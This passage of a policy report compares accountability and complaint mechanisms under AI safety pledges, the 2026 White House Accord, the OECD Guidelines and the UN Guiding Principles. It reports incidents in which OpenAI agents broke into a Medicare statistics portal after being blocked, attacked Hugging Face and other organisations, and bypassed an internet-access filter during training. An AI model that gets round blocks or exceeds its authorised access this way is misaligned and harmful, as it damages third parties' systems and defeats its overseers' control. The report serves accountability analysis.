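The OECD Guidelines have a much more developed system of checking, but it is aimed at governments. Every National Contact Point (NCP) reports to the OECD each year, and the OECD publishes the combined results. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, the report for 2024, shows that 41% of the 52 NCPs had the equivalent of one full-time employee or fewer. Six had no procedure for handling complaints, and six did nothing that year to promote the Guidelines.

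The OECD also organises peer reviews, in which staff from several NCPs examine another one:

1. The reviewers spend about six months collecting information and planning.
2. They visit for two or three days and meet officials, companies, trade unions and campaign groups.
3. They draft a report with recommendations, and the NCP under review checks the facts.
4. The OECD's Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct, made up of representatives of the adhering governments, discusses and approves the report.
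5. The OECD publishes it, and a year later the NCP reports back on what it has changed.

The whole review process takes about two years. Until 2024 governments could decline a review, and seven National Contact Points (NCPs) never went through one. The 2023 revision of the Guidelines made reviews compulsory, on a seven-year cycle that began in 2025.

The OECD reports that NCPs had fully or partly carried out 95% of the recommendations a year after their reviews. "Partly" may include recommendations on which little was done. Governments that volunteer for a review are also probably readier than others to act on it, so the compulsory cycle will be a better test. Even so, nobody reviews any institution behind either AI pledge this way, with a visit, interviews with its critics and a public report.

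The OECD checks governments' wider policies too, though less closely. For its *Responsible Business Outlook 2026*, the OECD (2026) surveyed the 52 adhering countries and the European Union about developments in 2025 and received 45 replies. Thirty-seven reported at least one measure to improve access to remedy. The survey records whether a measure exists but not whether it works, so it has the same limitation as the Hiroshima questionnaire for companies.

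The Guiding Principles have the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which Human Rights Watch thought inadequate in 2011. It visits countries, reports to the Human Rights Council and, like other UN human rights experts, can write to a company about an alleged abuse. The UN publishes these letters and any replies. This power makes the group the closest thing to a company inspector in any of the four systems. But it can't compel a company to answer or open its files, and its five part-time experts can pursue only a tiny fraction of the world's businesses.

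An NCP also examines individual companies, but only after someone files a complaint. If nobody does, an AI developer can go decades without any official asking how it carries out due diligence. Both older standards call for public reporting, but neither has a common questionnaire, a central register or a reporting timetable.

At company level, the Hiroshima reporting framework does more than the older standards because anyone can open one website, see which developers have reported and read their answers to the same questions. Critics who want to rebuild the AI pledges on the older model should keep this public reporting.

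The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines have no inspectors because they cover far more companies than any international secretariat could visit. The Seoul Commitments cover only twenty. A team the size of one peer review team could visit each of them for a few days every year, so the number of companies does not explain why the governments at Seoul arranged no visits. Confidentiality is a better explanation. Companies can't show the most important evidence, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon or how a company protects its weights, to a visiting panel from rival firms or foreign governments, though they could show it to an auditor bound by secrecy.

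### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of such an auditor. The accord's text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump now prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". All six companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments.

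Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
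- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls from outside.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This is a real improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which a company may answer that no outsider is involved. It also includes internal audit and a board committee responsible for risk, two of the things that Stelling and colleagues found missing from most safety frameworks. Six companies probably would not have agreed to it without the summer's incidents. The clause on models that break into other systems seems to be a response to them.

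The auditor's task is narrow, however. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak control that works as designed, and would have no reason to ask whether a threshold for biological weapons is too high. SaferAI's scores address whether the framework is strong enough but can't show whether the controls operate as intended, so an audit under the Accord and an outside review of the framework would complement each other.

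Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to shared standards and can lose their licences. The Accord leaves the standards to the signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to write them.

The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four clauses requires the company to publish anything, so the public could learn that an audit took place without learning the result. The companies could fix this without a new agreement. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul Commitments, they have already agreed to be open about how they carry out their promises, and those that report to the OECD could summarise the audit in their reports, as Bogen and colleagues recommend.

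Readers who know the older standards may misread the word "remediated" in the Accord. It refers to fixing faults in a company's controls, and none of the four layers covers people a model has already harmed.

The government took on no role in checking. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

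None of the four clauses has a deadline, so it is hard to say whether a company is late in carrying them out. One change at a signatory since then fits the first layer. CNA reported that OpenAI said in October it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off their internet access. But OpenAI was responding to attacks by its own agents, and it was describing its own controls. The first evidence that a company is keeping the Accord's distinctive promise would be the name of an auditor.

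## Where an affected person can complain

The checks under the AI pledges and the White House Accord give a harmed person no one to complain to. Of the older standards, however, the Guiding Principles describe what a fair complaints channel looks like, and the OECD Guidelines require each adhering government to run one, called a National Contact Point (NCP). How much this omission weakens the pledges depends on what happens to people who complain, and the NCPs have a mixed record.

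### Remedy in the Guiding Principles

Principle 25 places the main duty on states, which must take appropriate steps to give people access to an effective remedy when a company abuses their human rights within the state's territory or jurisdiction. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm "should provide for or cooperate in" remedying it, as quoted in a United Nations report on remedy. A company linked to the harm only through a business partner may help, but the Principles do not require it to provide remedy itself.

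Principles 26 to 30 cover three kinds of grievance mechanism:

- **Courts.** States should lower the barriers that keep victims out, such as cost and the difficulty of suing a parent company over what its subsidiary did.
- **Government channels outside the courts.** These include labour tribunals and ombudsmen, and Ruggie gives the NCPs as another example.
- **Channels that no single government runs.** Companies should set up their own or join a shared one, and industry schemes should have one too. Regional and international human rights bodies also belong here.

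According to the text reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 3*, courts and government complaint channels should be the foundation for remedy, while a company's own channel can offer "early-stage recourse and resolution". A company's channel must not stop a victim from going to court.

UN Guiding Principle 31 sets eight criteria for complaint channels outside the courts. The criteria came out of five pilot projects in 2009 and 2010, described in Shift's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms*.

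1. **Legitimate:** the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
2. **Accessible:** those people know about it and get help if they face barriers.
3. **Predictable:** it has a known procedure with a rough timetable.
4. **Equitable:** complainants can get the information and advice they need to argue on fair terms.
5. **Transparent:** it keeps the parties informed and publishes enough about its performance.
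6. **Rights-compatible:** its outcomes respect human rights.
7. **A source of learning:** the people who run it use complaints to prevent later harm.
8. **Based on dialogue:** this applies only to company channels. The company consults the people who may use the channel about its design, and seeks agreed solutions.

The eighth test exists because a company cannot credibly decide a complaint against itself. If the company and the complainant can't agree, an independent third party should decide. The Seoul Commitments have no such rule for disputes about a company's thresholds.

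### How an NCP handles a complaint

Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can file a complaint, which the OECD calls a specific instance. The complainant need not be the victim. The company must operate in or from the NCP's country, but the harm can be anywhere, and since 2000 complaints have concerned events in more than 110 countries and territories. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), which reports on the NCPs' work in 2025, divides the procedure into five steps:

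1. **Coordination.** If a case involves more than one adhering country, their NCPs agree on which will lead. Usually it is the one where the company has its headquarters. That happened in two-thirds of the 15 cases closed in 2025 in which the headquarters and the harm were in different adhering countries. The OECD's explanation is that complainants and NCPs often want the company to change its policies, and headquarters decides those.
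2. **Initial assessment.** The NCP decides whether the issues deserve further examination. It considers, among other things, whether the complainant has a genuine interest, whether there is some evidence and whether the company is connected to the problem. Accepting a case is not a finding against the company.
3. **Good offices.** The NCP offers to help the parties reach an agreement, most often through mediation. Either side can decline.
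4. **Conclusion.** The NCP publishes a final statement. It may include recommendations, and some NCPs also decide whether the company observed the Guidelines.
5. **Follow-up.** The NCP checks later whether the company has kept an agreement or acted on the recommendations.

The whole procedure should take 12 to 14 months, but cases that ended in 2025 took about 29 months on average, six months less than the year before.

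### What complainants get

National Contact Points (NCPs) received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals filed 71% of them. The NCPs closed 56 cases that year, many of which dated from earlier years.

| Cases closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected at the initial assessment | 26 |
| Accepted, and ended in agreement | 7 |
| Accepted, and ended without agreement | 23 |
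| **Total** | **56** |

One in eight closed cases ended in agreement, as did just under one in four of the cases that an NCP accepted. The OECD's headline figure is that 25% of mediated cases led to agreement. NCPs mediated in 40% of the 30 accepted cases, which would mean three agreements from twelve mediated cases. The other four agreements must have been reached without mediation, unless the OECD counted differently.

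An agreement also doesn't guarantee remedy, since a company can agree to improve a policy and do nothing for the people the old policy harmed. The OECD's totals don't separate agreements that included remedy from those that didn't, so probably fewer than seven complainants received compensation or an apology.

NCPs accepted 86% of the 14 closed cases brought by campaign groups, 63% of the eight brought by trade unions and only 39% of the 28 brought by individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals have trouble building a viable case and misunderstand what an NCP can do. Someone harmed by an AI system would therefore be much more likely to have a complaint accepted with an organisation behind them. NCPs have also asked for training on how to deal with complaints that people generate with AI.

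### The weaknesses of NCPs

A company can refuse to take part in talks. Refusal was the main reason for failure in 39% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2025, down from 59% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. NCPs are therefore getting better at persuading companies to take part, even if fewer of the talks succeed.

An NCP can't order a company to pay, hand over documents or turn up. Its strongest tool is a public finding. In 2025 NCPs issued such findings in seven cases, all against the company, but only seven of the 52 NCPs have issued any in the past three years. Recommendations are more common and easier to ignore. NCPs had planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but they reported following up only six cases in 2025, whatever year those cases were from. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of the six cases and none in another two. In the remaining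 two, the NCP did not reach a view.

Some governments give the findings a little more weight. About one in six NCPs tells the officials who decide on export credits and other trade support that a company is involved in a complaint. This could matter to a mining company that needs state backing abroad, but it probably matters less to an AI developer with private investors.

NCPs vary in independence because governments can organise them as they like. Twenty of the 52 consist of officials from a single ministry, who may be judging companies that their colleagues are trying to attract. Four consist of outside experts. In Australia, the Treasury runs the secretariat and contracts independent examiners to handle complaints, according to the Australian NCP's fact sheet (AusNCP, 2026). The examiners must disclose conflicts of interest, according to OECD Watch's *NCP Australia*.

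A poorly performing NCP can improve, as Australia's has. An independent review of its earlier structure ranked it among the worst performers in the world, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report summarising findings of OECD National Contact Point independent review is published*. It now has more than three full-time staff, compared with an average of fewer than two, and is among the eight best-staffed NCPs.

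Campaigners who use the system have become somewhat less negative about it. *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, describes an OECD Watch review of 250 complaints from the system's first 15 years, which "almost never" led to companies being held accountable. In its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), OECD Watch accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedy and changed what companies do. It still finds large differences between countries, and it wants binding law because it thinks voluntary standards alone don't make companies act responsibly.

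### Complaints against technology companies

In the best-known technology case, the British campaign group Privacy International and four other organisations complained to the UK NCP about Gamma International UK in February 2013. Gamma sold FinFisher, software that police and intelligence agencies use to take over a target's computer or phone. The groups alleged that Bahrain's government had used FinFisher against pro-democracy activists.

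In its final statement of December 2014, the UK NCP said it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. But it found that Gamma had not acted consistently with the OECD Guidelines, because the company had no human rights policy and no due diligence that would protect people against misuse of its products. Among other things, it recommended that Gamma cooperate with official remedy processes if evidence of misuse emerged. When the NCP followed up, it reported that Gamma had made no progress.

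The activists got a public finding but no remedy. The case is still a useful precedent for AI because the NCP judged the company's precautions without proof of what its customer had done. Someone complaining about an AI developer will rarely be able to show what a particular user did with a model, or what the developer's tests had found. They can cite Gamma to argue that the developer should have had better safeguards and checked its customers.

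Three cases that ended in 2025 bear on AI in other ways. The OECD summarises all of them.

A drivers' alliance complained about Uber to the Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) in April 2021, partly over how the company blocks drivers from its app. Four years later the NCP found that Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the handling of drivers' grievances, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the allegations of racial bias. It also criticised Uber for involving drivers too little in decisions that affect them. Mediation never started because the two sides couldn't agree on its terms. Of the cases here, this is the closest to AI, because an automated system caused the harm and the drivers could describe it.

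The Norwegian telecoms company Telenor sold its Myanmar business to a Lebanese group whose owners have a history of working in authoritarian countries. SOMO complained on behalf of 474 Myanmar organisations. In mediation, the parties agreed to explore a fund or similar scheme to help people at risk because of their digital records, but later disagreed over it. In December 2025 the NCP found that Telenor should take an active part in remedy and recommended that it keep working on the scheme.

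Two French members of parliament complained about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer, and the French NCP found that it had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the finding. Neither China nor Singapore has an NCP, but a Chinese AI developer that sells its models in France could face a complaint there in the same way.

The OECD counts AI and social media companies in the information and communication sector, which accounted for 13 of the 120 complaints in 2025, nearly double the sector's historical average. The OECD gives no separate figure for AI, but it notes that the NCPs' role in AI cases may keep changing now that its AI guidance is out.

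### What the AI pledges offer

The Hiroshima Code encourages developers to let outsiders and users report "issues and vulnerabilities" after a system is released, for example by offering bounties or prizes. The Seoul Commitments include much the same practice among the eight that signatories affirmed. Neither text goes beyond this kind of reporting, which is consistent with the OECD's AI guidance leaving the Code out of its remedy table.

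These channels are worth having, and they do well on one of the eight tests because a developer learns from each reported flaw, but they do badly on most of the others. They suit security researchers, who know what a vulnerability is and how to document it. A woman who finds sexual deepfakes of herself online can report that a model made them, and the developer may then fix the model. Neither pledge commits the developer to answering her, helping her get the images removed or compensating her. The developer also decides alone what counts as an issue.

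A company could turn such a channel into a grievance mechanism without changing either pledge. It would have to accept complaints about harm as well as about flaws, publish how long it takes to reply, and let someone independent decide the cases it can't settle. People can already bring some complaints under existing laws. The privacy group noyb, for instance, has a case pending under EU data protection law over a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused a man of murdering two of his children.

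### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it give the server instructions without a password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, listed others and wrote a small test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

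Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in, after reviewing billions of past runs |
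| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

The public learned of the incident on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the delay. His deputy stressed that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

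OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for members of the public who spot security flaws. The AI pledges encourage companies to set up this kind of channel to receive reports, but here an AI company used one to report a flaw to a government agency. Agency staff took almost 36 hours to open the message, which described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's website and recommended that its team investigate. They confirmed the flaw and closed it, as a security team should. Ministers did not learn for another week that someone else's agent had broken in. An intrusion reported through a channel designed for flaws tends to look like the victim's technical problem.

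The incident harmed the agency, which had to investigate and shut a public service, and the researchers who lost access to the portal. No patient is known to have been harmed. Still, the agency, a patients' group or a worried citizen might reasonably want an explanation and some assurance that it won't happen again. Where they could complain depends on the document.

Under the Seoul Commitments, an affected person can complain only to OpenAI. The United States is the only government with a role, and none of its roles involves complaints.

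Under the Hiroshima Code, they could report the matter to OpenAI as an issue. The Code also asks developers to report incidents to governments "as appropriate", so waiting four weeks did not clearly breach it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The OECD could remove OpenAI from the list of participants if the company's answers to the OECD's questionnaire misdescribed its conduct, but that would not help Services Australia.

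Principle 22 of the Guiding Principles applies in full because OpenAI caused this harm directly, through its own agent in its own test. OpenAI has since provided some remedy, in the form of an apology and a partial guarantee against repetition. On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also promised to notify victims immediately in future, review agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor the training of new models more closely.

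But OpenAI did this after a prime minister had complained to its chief executive and a parliament had called a hearing. A small business whose website an agent had damaged would have had no such help, and would have needed a way to complain to the company. OpenAI's published channels include a form for its users in Australia, but the form covers only complaints under the country's Online Safety Act. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers only the company's own personnel, so neither would fit the business's complaint.

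The courts are the other route under the Guiding Principles. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that developers and the people who deploy agents could be liable for hacking, but that the law is a "minefield". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that police have not investigated the Medicare case because nobody formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law.

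Under the OECD Guidelines, anyone with a genuine interest could file a complaint, including a patients' group or, as in the Shein case, a member of parliament. It would be odd for the agency itself to complain, because it would be asking one part of the Australian government to judge its dispute with a company. A complaint could argue that OpenAI did too little due diligence before giving an unreleased model access to the open internet, and that it told the victim too late.

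A complaint about OpenAI could go to the Australian or the American NCP. The Australian NCP accepts complaints only about multinationals legally registered in Australia or Australian companies abroad, according to AusNCP's *Submit a complaint*, so a complainant would first have to establish that OpenAI has a registered company there. The American NCP covers OpenAI because the company has its headquarters in the United States. Australia would be the better venue for a complainant who wants a decision, because if the parties don't settle, an examiner there decides whether the company observed the Guidelines, according to AusNCP's *Complaints process*.

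No NCP complaint about the Medicare incident is publicly known as of early December 2026. A very recent one might not show up yet, because NCPs often publish nothing until they finish the initial assessment. A complaint filed in October that took as long as the average case in 2025 would end around March 2029, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

People can complain this way, but the process is slow and nobody seems to have used it. Its main advantage over the pledges is that an independent examiner would have to consider whether OpenAI did wrong, no matter who complained or how little political influence they had.

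### Harm that nobody can undo

Most irreversible harm leaves survivors whom a complaint can still help, though defenders of the pledges are right that a complaint is no use after a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help. The Myanmar organisations could not undo Telenor's sale, but they asked for support for people still in danger because of their phone records. That is a sensible remedy when some of the harm is done and some is still to come. A developer whose model leaked people's medical histories could owe them similar support.

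Critics of the pledges also reply that complaints expose small failures before large ones happen. Ruggie made this argument for companies' own complaint channels, which he expected to reveal patterns in what a company does wrong. The events of 2026 give it some support. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its platform on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found the Medicare break-in, along with many other victims that had not come forward. It has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

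A complaints channel is useful only to people who know they have been harmed. In the Medicare case, Services Australia didn't know about the breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. For agents that break into other people's systems, a duty to tell the victim therefore has to come first.

NCPs are also too slow to give early warning. The whole network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, too few to handle even a small fraction of the grievances of hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Early warning has to come from the companies' own channels, with the NCPs as a place to appeal when a company ignores or mishandles a complaint.

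How well complaints warn of disaster also depends on the kind of disaster. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle behaves the same way whether it is seeking statistics on skin medicine or control of a power grid, so a complaint about a small harm can reveal a major danger. But someone who uses a model to help make a weapon, such as a pathogen, has no reason to complain, and there may be no earlier victim of a lesser harm who could. Protection against that risk has to come almost entirely from testing and thresholds.

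## Whether companies kept the pledges

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can check whether the document exists. Each also promised to stop work on any model it could not make safe enough. There is much less evidence on whether companies have kept this second promise, partly because the frameworks are so vague that outsiders struggle to tell, as Stelling and colleagues found.

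### Who published a safety framework

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories. Ten had not publicly carried out every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that met the commitments, four that met them in part and six that fell short. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, including the six that met the commitments.

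METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of what signatories have published. An early version listed seven companies without a framework, including Nvidia, which then published one. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and still counted twelve in December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
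| Published a document of another kind (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR lists both companies separately from the six. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment. The eight must include IBM and Samsung.

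METR's December list is the latest full count. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has more recent information on some companies. It reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework by 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. For the other four companies, the December list remains the best evidence.

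The Seoul Commitments apply to frontier AI, so some of the missing companies could argue that they don't build such models and have nothing to put in a framework. That might excuse Inflection, which had already turned to business software when it signed. The argument is weak for Mistral and Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute includes among nine leading AI companies. Z.ai's absence is also odd because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute found no other leader of the nine companies among the signatories.

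The timing suggests that the deadline prompted companies to publish their frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other nine of the twelve came afterwards, several of them in the days around the Paris summit. Some of those nine companies might have published anyway. Only one more company published a framework after the deadline, and the companies that missed it faced no consequences.

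Some published frameworks also leave out things the company promised to include. Under paragraph IV, each signatory should set out when it would stop developing a model as well as when it would stop deploying one. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories appear on both lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause. It did not assess G42 or Microsoft.

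### What the summits did about it

Governments tied the deadline to the Paris summit but did not use the summit to announce which companies had delivered. In the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants commended the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they did not name any company or mention the frameworks.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* claims that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. This is a slight overstatement, since the summit's statement refers to them, but nothing in the statement would have put pressure on a company that hadn't published anything.

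Fifty-eight countries, including South Korea, signed the statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The UK, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, refused, and so did the United States. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Those objections would have been a good reason for the UK to publish its own account of the Seoul promises, which it had helped to obtain. The American refusal also mattered because eleven of the twenty companies that made those promises have their headquarters in the United States.

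The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its official declaration did not mention frontier AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. Developers made new promises there to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve tests in different languages. IAPS called these promises a retreat from those made in Seoul. It also noted that several Seoul signatories still had no framework, and it described no official review of the Seoul pledge.

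In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI has since committed to tracking what companies and governments agreed at each summit and how far they have carried it out. This would be useful, but like the work of METR and SaferAI, it would depend on what companies choose to disclose.

### Google and the missing safety report

Google was the first signatory to be seriously accused of breaking the Seoul Commitments through its conduct. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said that documentation would follow. In mid-April it published a short model card, a summary of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Outside researchers complained that the card contained too little about severe risks.

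In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its outside testers included the UK's AI Security Institute.

The parliamentarians had a good argument about the purpose of the pledge. People could use the model for weeks before they could read anything about its safety, and an experimental release is still a deployment. The pledge's wording supports them less. Paragraph I required Google to assess the model before deploying it, and Google said it had. Paragraph VII required it to be open about how it was carrying out its promises, and signatories also affirmed the practice of reporting publicly what their models can and can't do, but neither provision sets a date. A report published three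 weeks after release therefore breaks no clear rule. The Hiroshima Code comes closer to such a rule, since it calls for a report on every significant new release, but it sets no deadline either.

Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Under the Seoul text, Google's home government is the US government, although the company's AI laboratory is headquartered in London. The text gives British parliamentarians no role, and the British government cannot rule on a breach even though it helped broker the pledge. Google responded through the press, and the matter ended there. A complaint to the UK's National Contact Point under the OECD Guidelines might well have failed too, but the office would have had to consider it and publish a conclusion.

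### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's dispute is about its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR lists four later versions of the policy.

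Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that stops alone leaves less careful ones to set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it may be right if rivals keep going. But every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. The Seoul Commitments partly addressed this problem because the companies made the same promise at the same time, and Paragraph IV has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

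Whether Anthropic broke the Commitments depends on how one reads the "evolve" clause. Under a literal reading, the clause covers paragraph IV, and Anthropic followed the text by publishing its reasons.

On the opposing reading, the clause lets companies change their approaches to achieving three outcomes, the first of which is effective risk management. A better test or a different safeguard would be a new approach to that outcome, but giving up the promise to stop looks more like abandoning part of it. Most people who heard the announcement in May 2024 probably understood the promise this way, though the drafters could easily have excluded paragraph IV from the clause and didn't.

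A signatory can also change its threshold without changing its promise. Each company decides what risk is intolerable, so it could count only the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already make possible. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition works roughly like this. A company with such a threshold could release a very dangerous model without breaking paragraph IV if a rival's model already posed the same danger.

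Changing a policy is different from acting on the change. Anthropic would break paragraph IV most clearly by continuing to develop or deploy a model that it had itself placed above its threshold, and no public evidence shows that it has done so. The Commitments contain no procedure for removing a signatory that does this.

The companies' support for pausing has become conditional. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. All three want companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others can verify, and none offered to go first. In 2024, each of these companies had promised to stop without waiting for others.

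### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has come closest to doing what paragraph IV describes. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

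On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, when it was used to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as critical for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

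A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI resumed training in October.

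OpenAI appears to have kept its promise for the original Astra, though there is some doubt about the weeks before 7 August. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards at the critical level "irrespective of deployment plans", so they have to be in place during development. Paragraph IV also lets a company continue once it has brought the risk back below its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it had. But if some internal work had to stop because it did not meet the tighter controls, OpenAI had been doing that work under weaker ones. Only OpenAI could establish whether Astra had already reached the critical level by then.

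The September decisions went further than the Seoul Commitments require. In December 2025, METR listed three dangers that OpenAI's framework covered: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a valuable product, even though the company may have had no threshold for it to cross, since an agent that oversteps its instructions doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories.

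Defenders of voluntary pledges can fairly cite OpenAI's action as proof that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the pledge was the reason. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other organisations and while governments and the press were watching closely. It might have done the same if it had signed nothing at Seoul.

Outsiders could not have forced either pause and had no right to be told that one was needed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for the institute's index published in July, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The Seoul Commitments do not require companies to have one.

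### The White House promises of 2023

Individual episodes can mislead because they tend to involve the companies that attract the most attention. A study of an older pledge covers more companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the sixteen had kept them.

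They worked as follows:

1. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.
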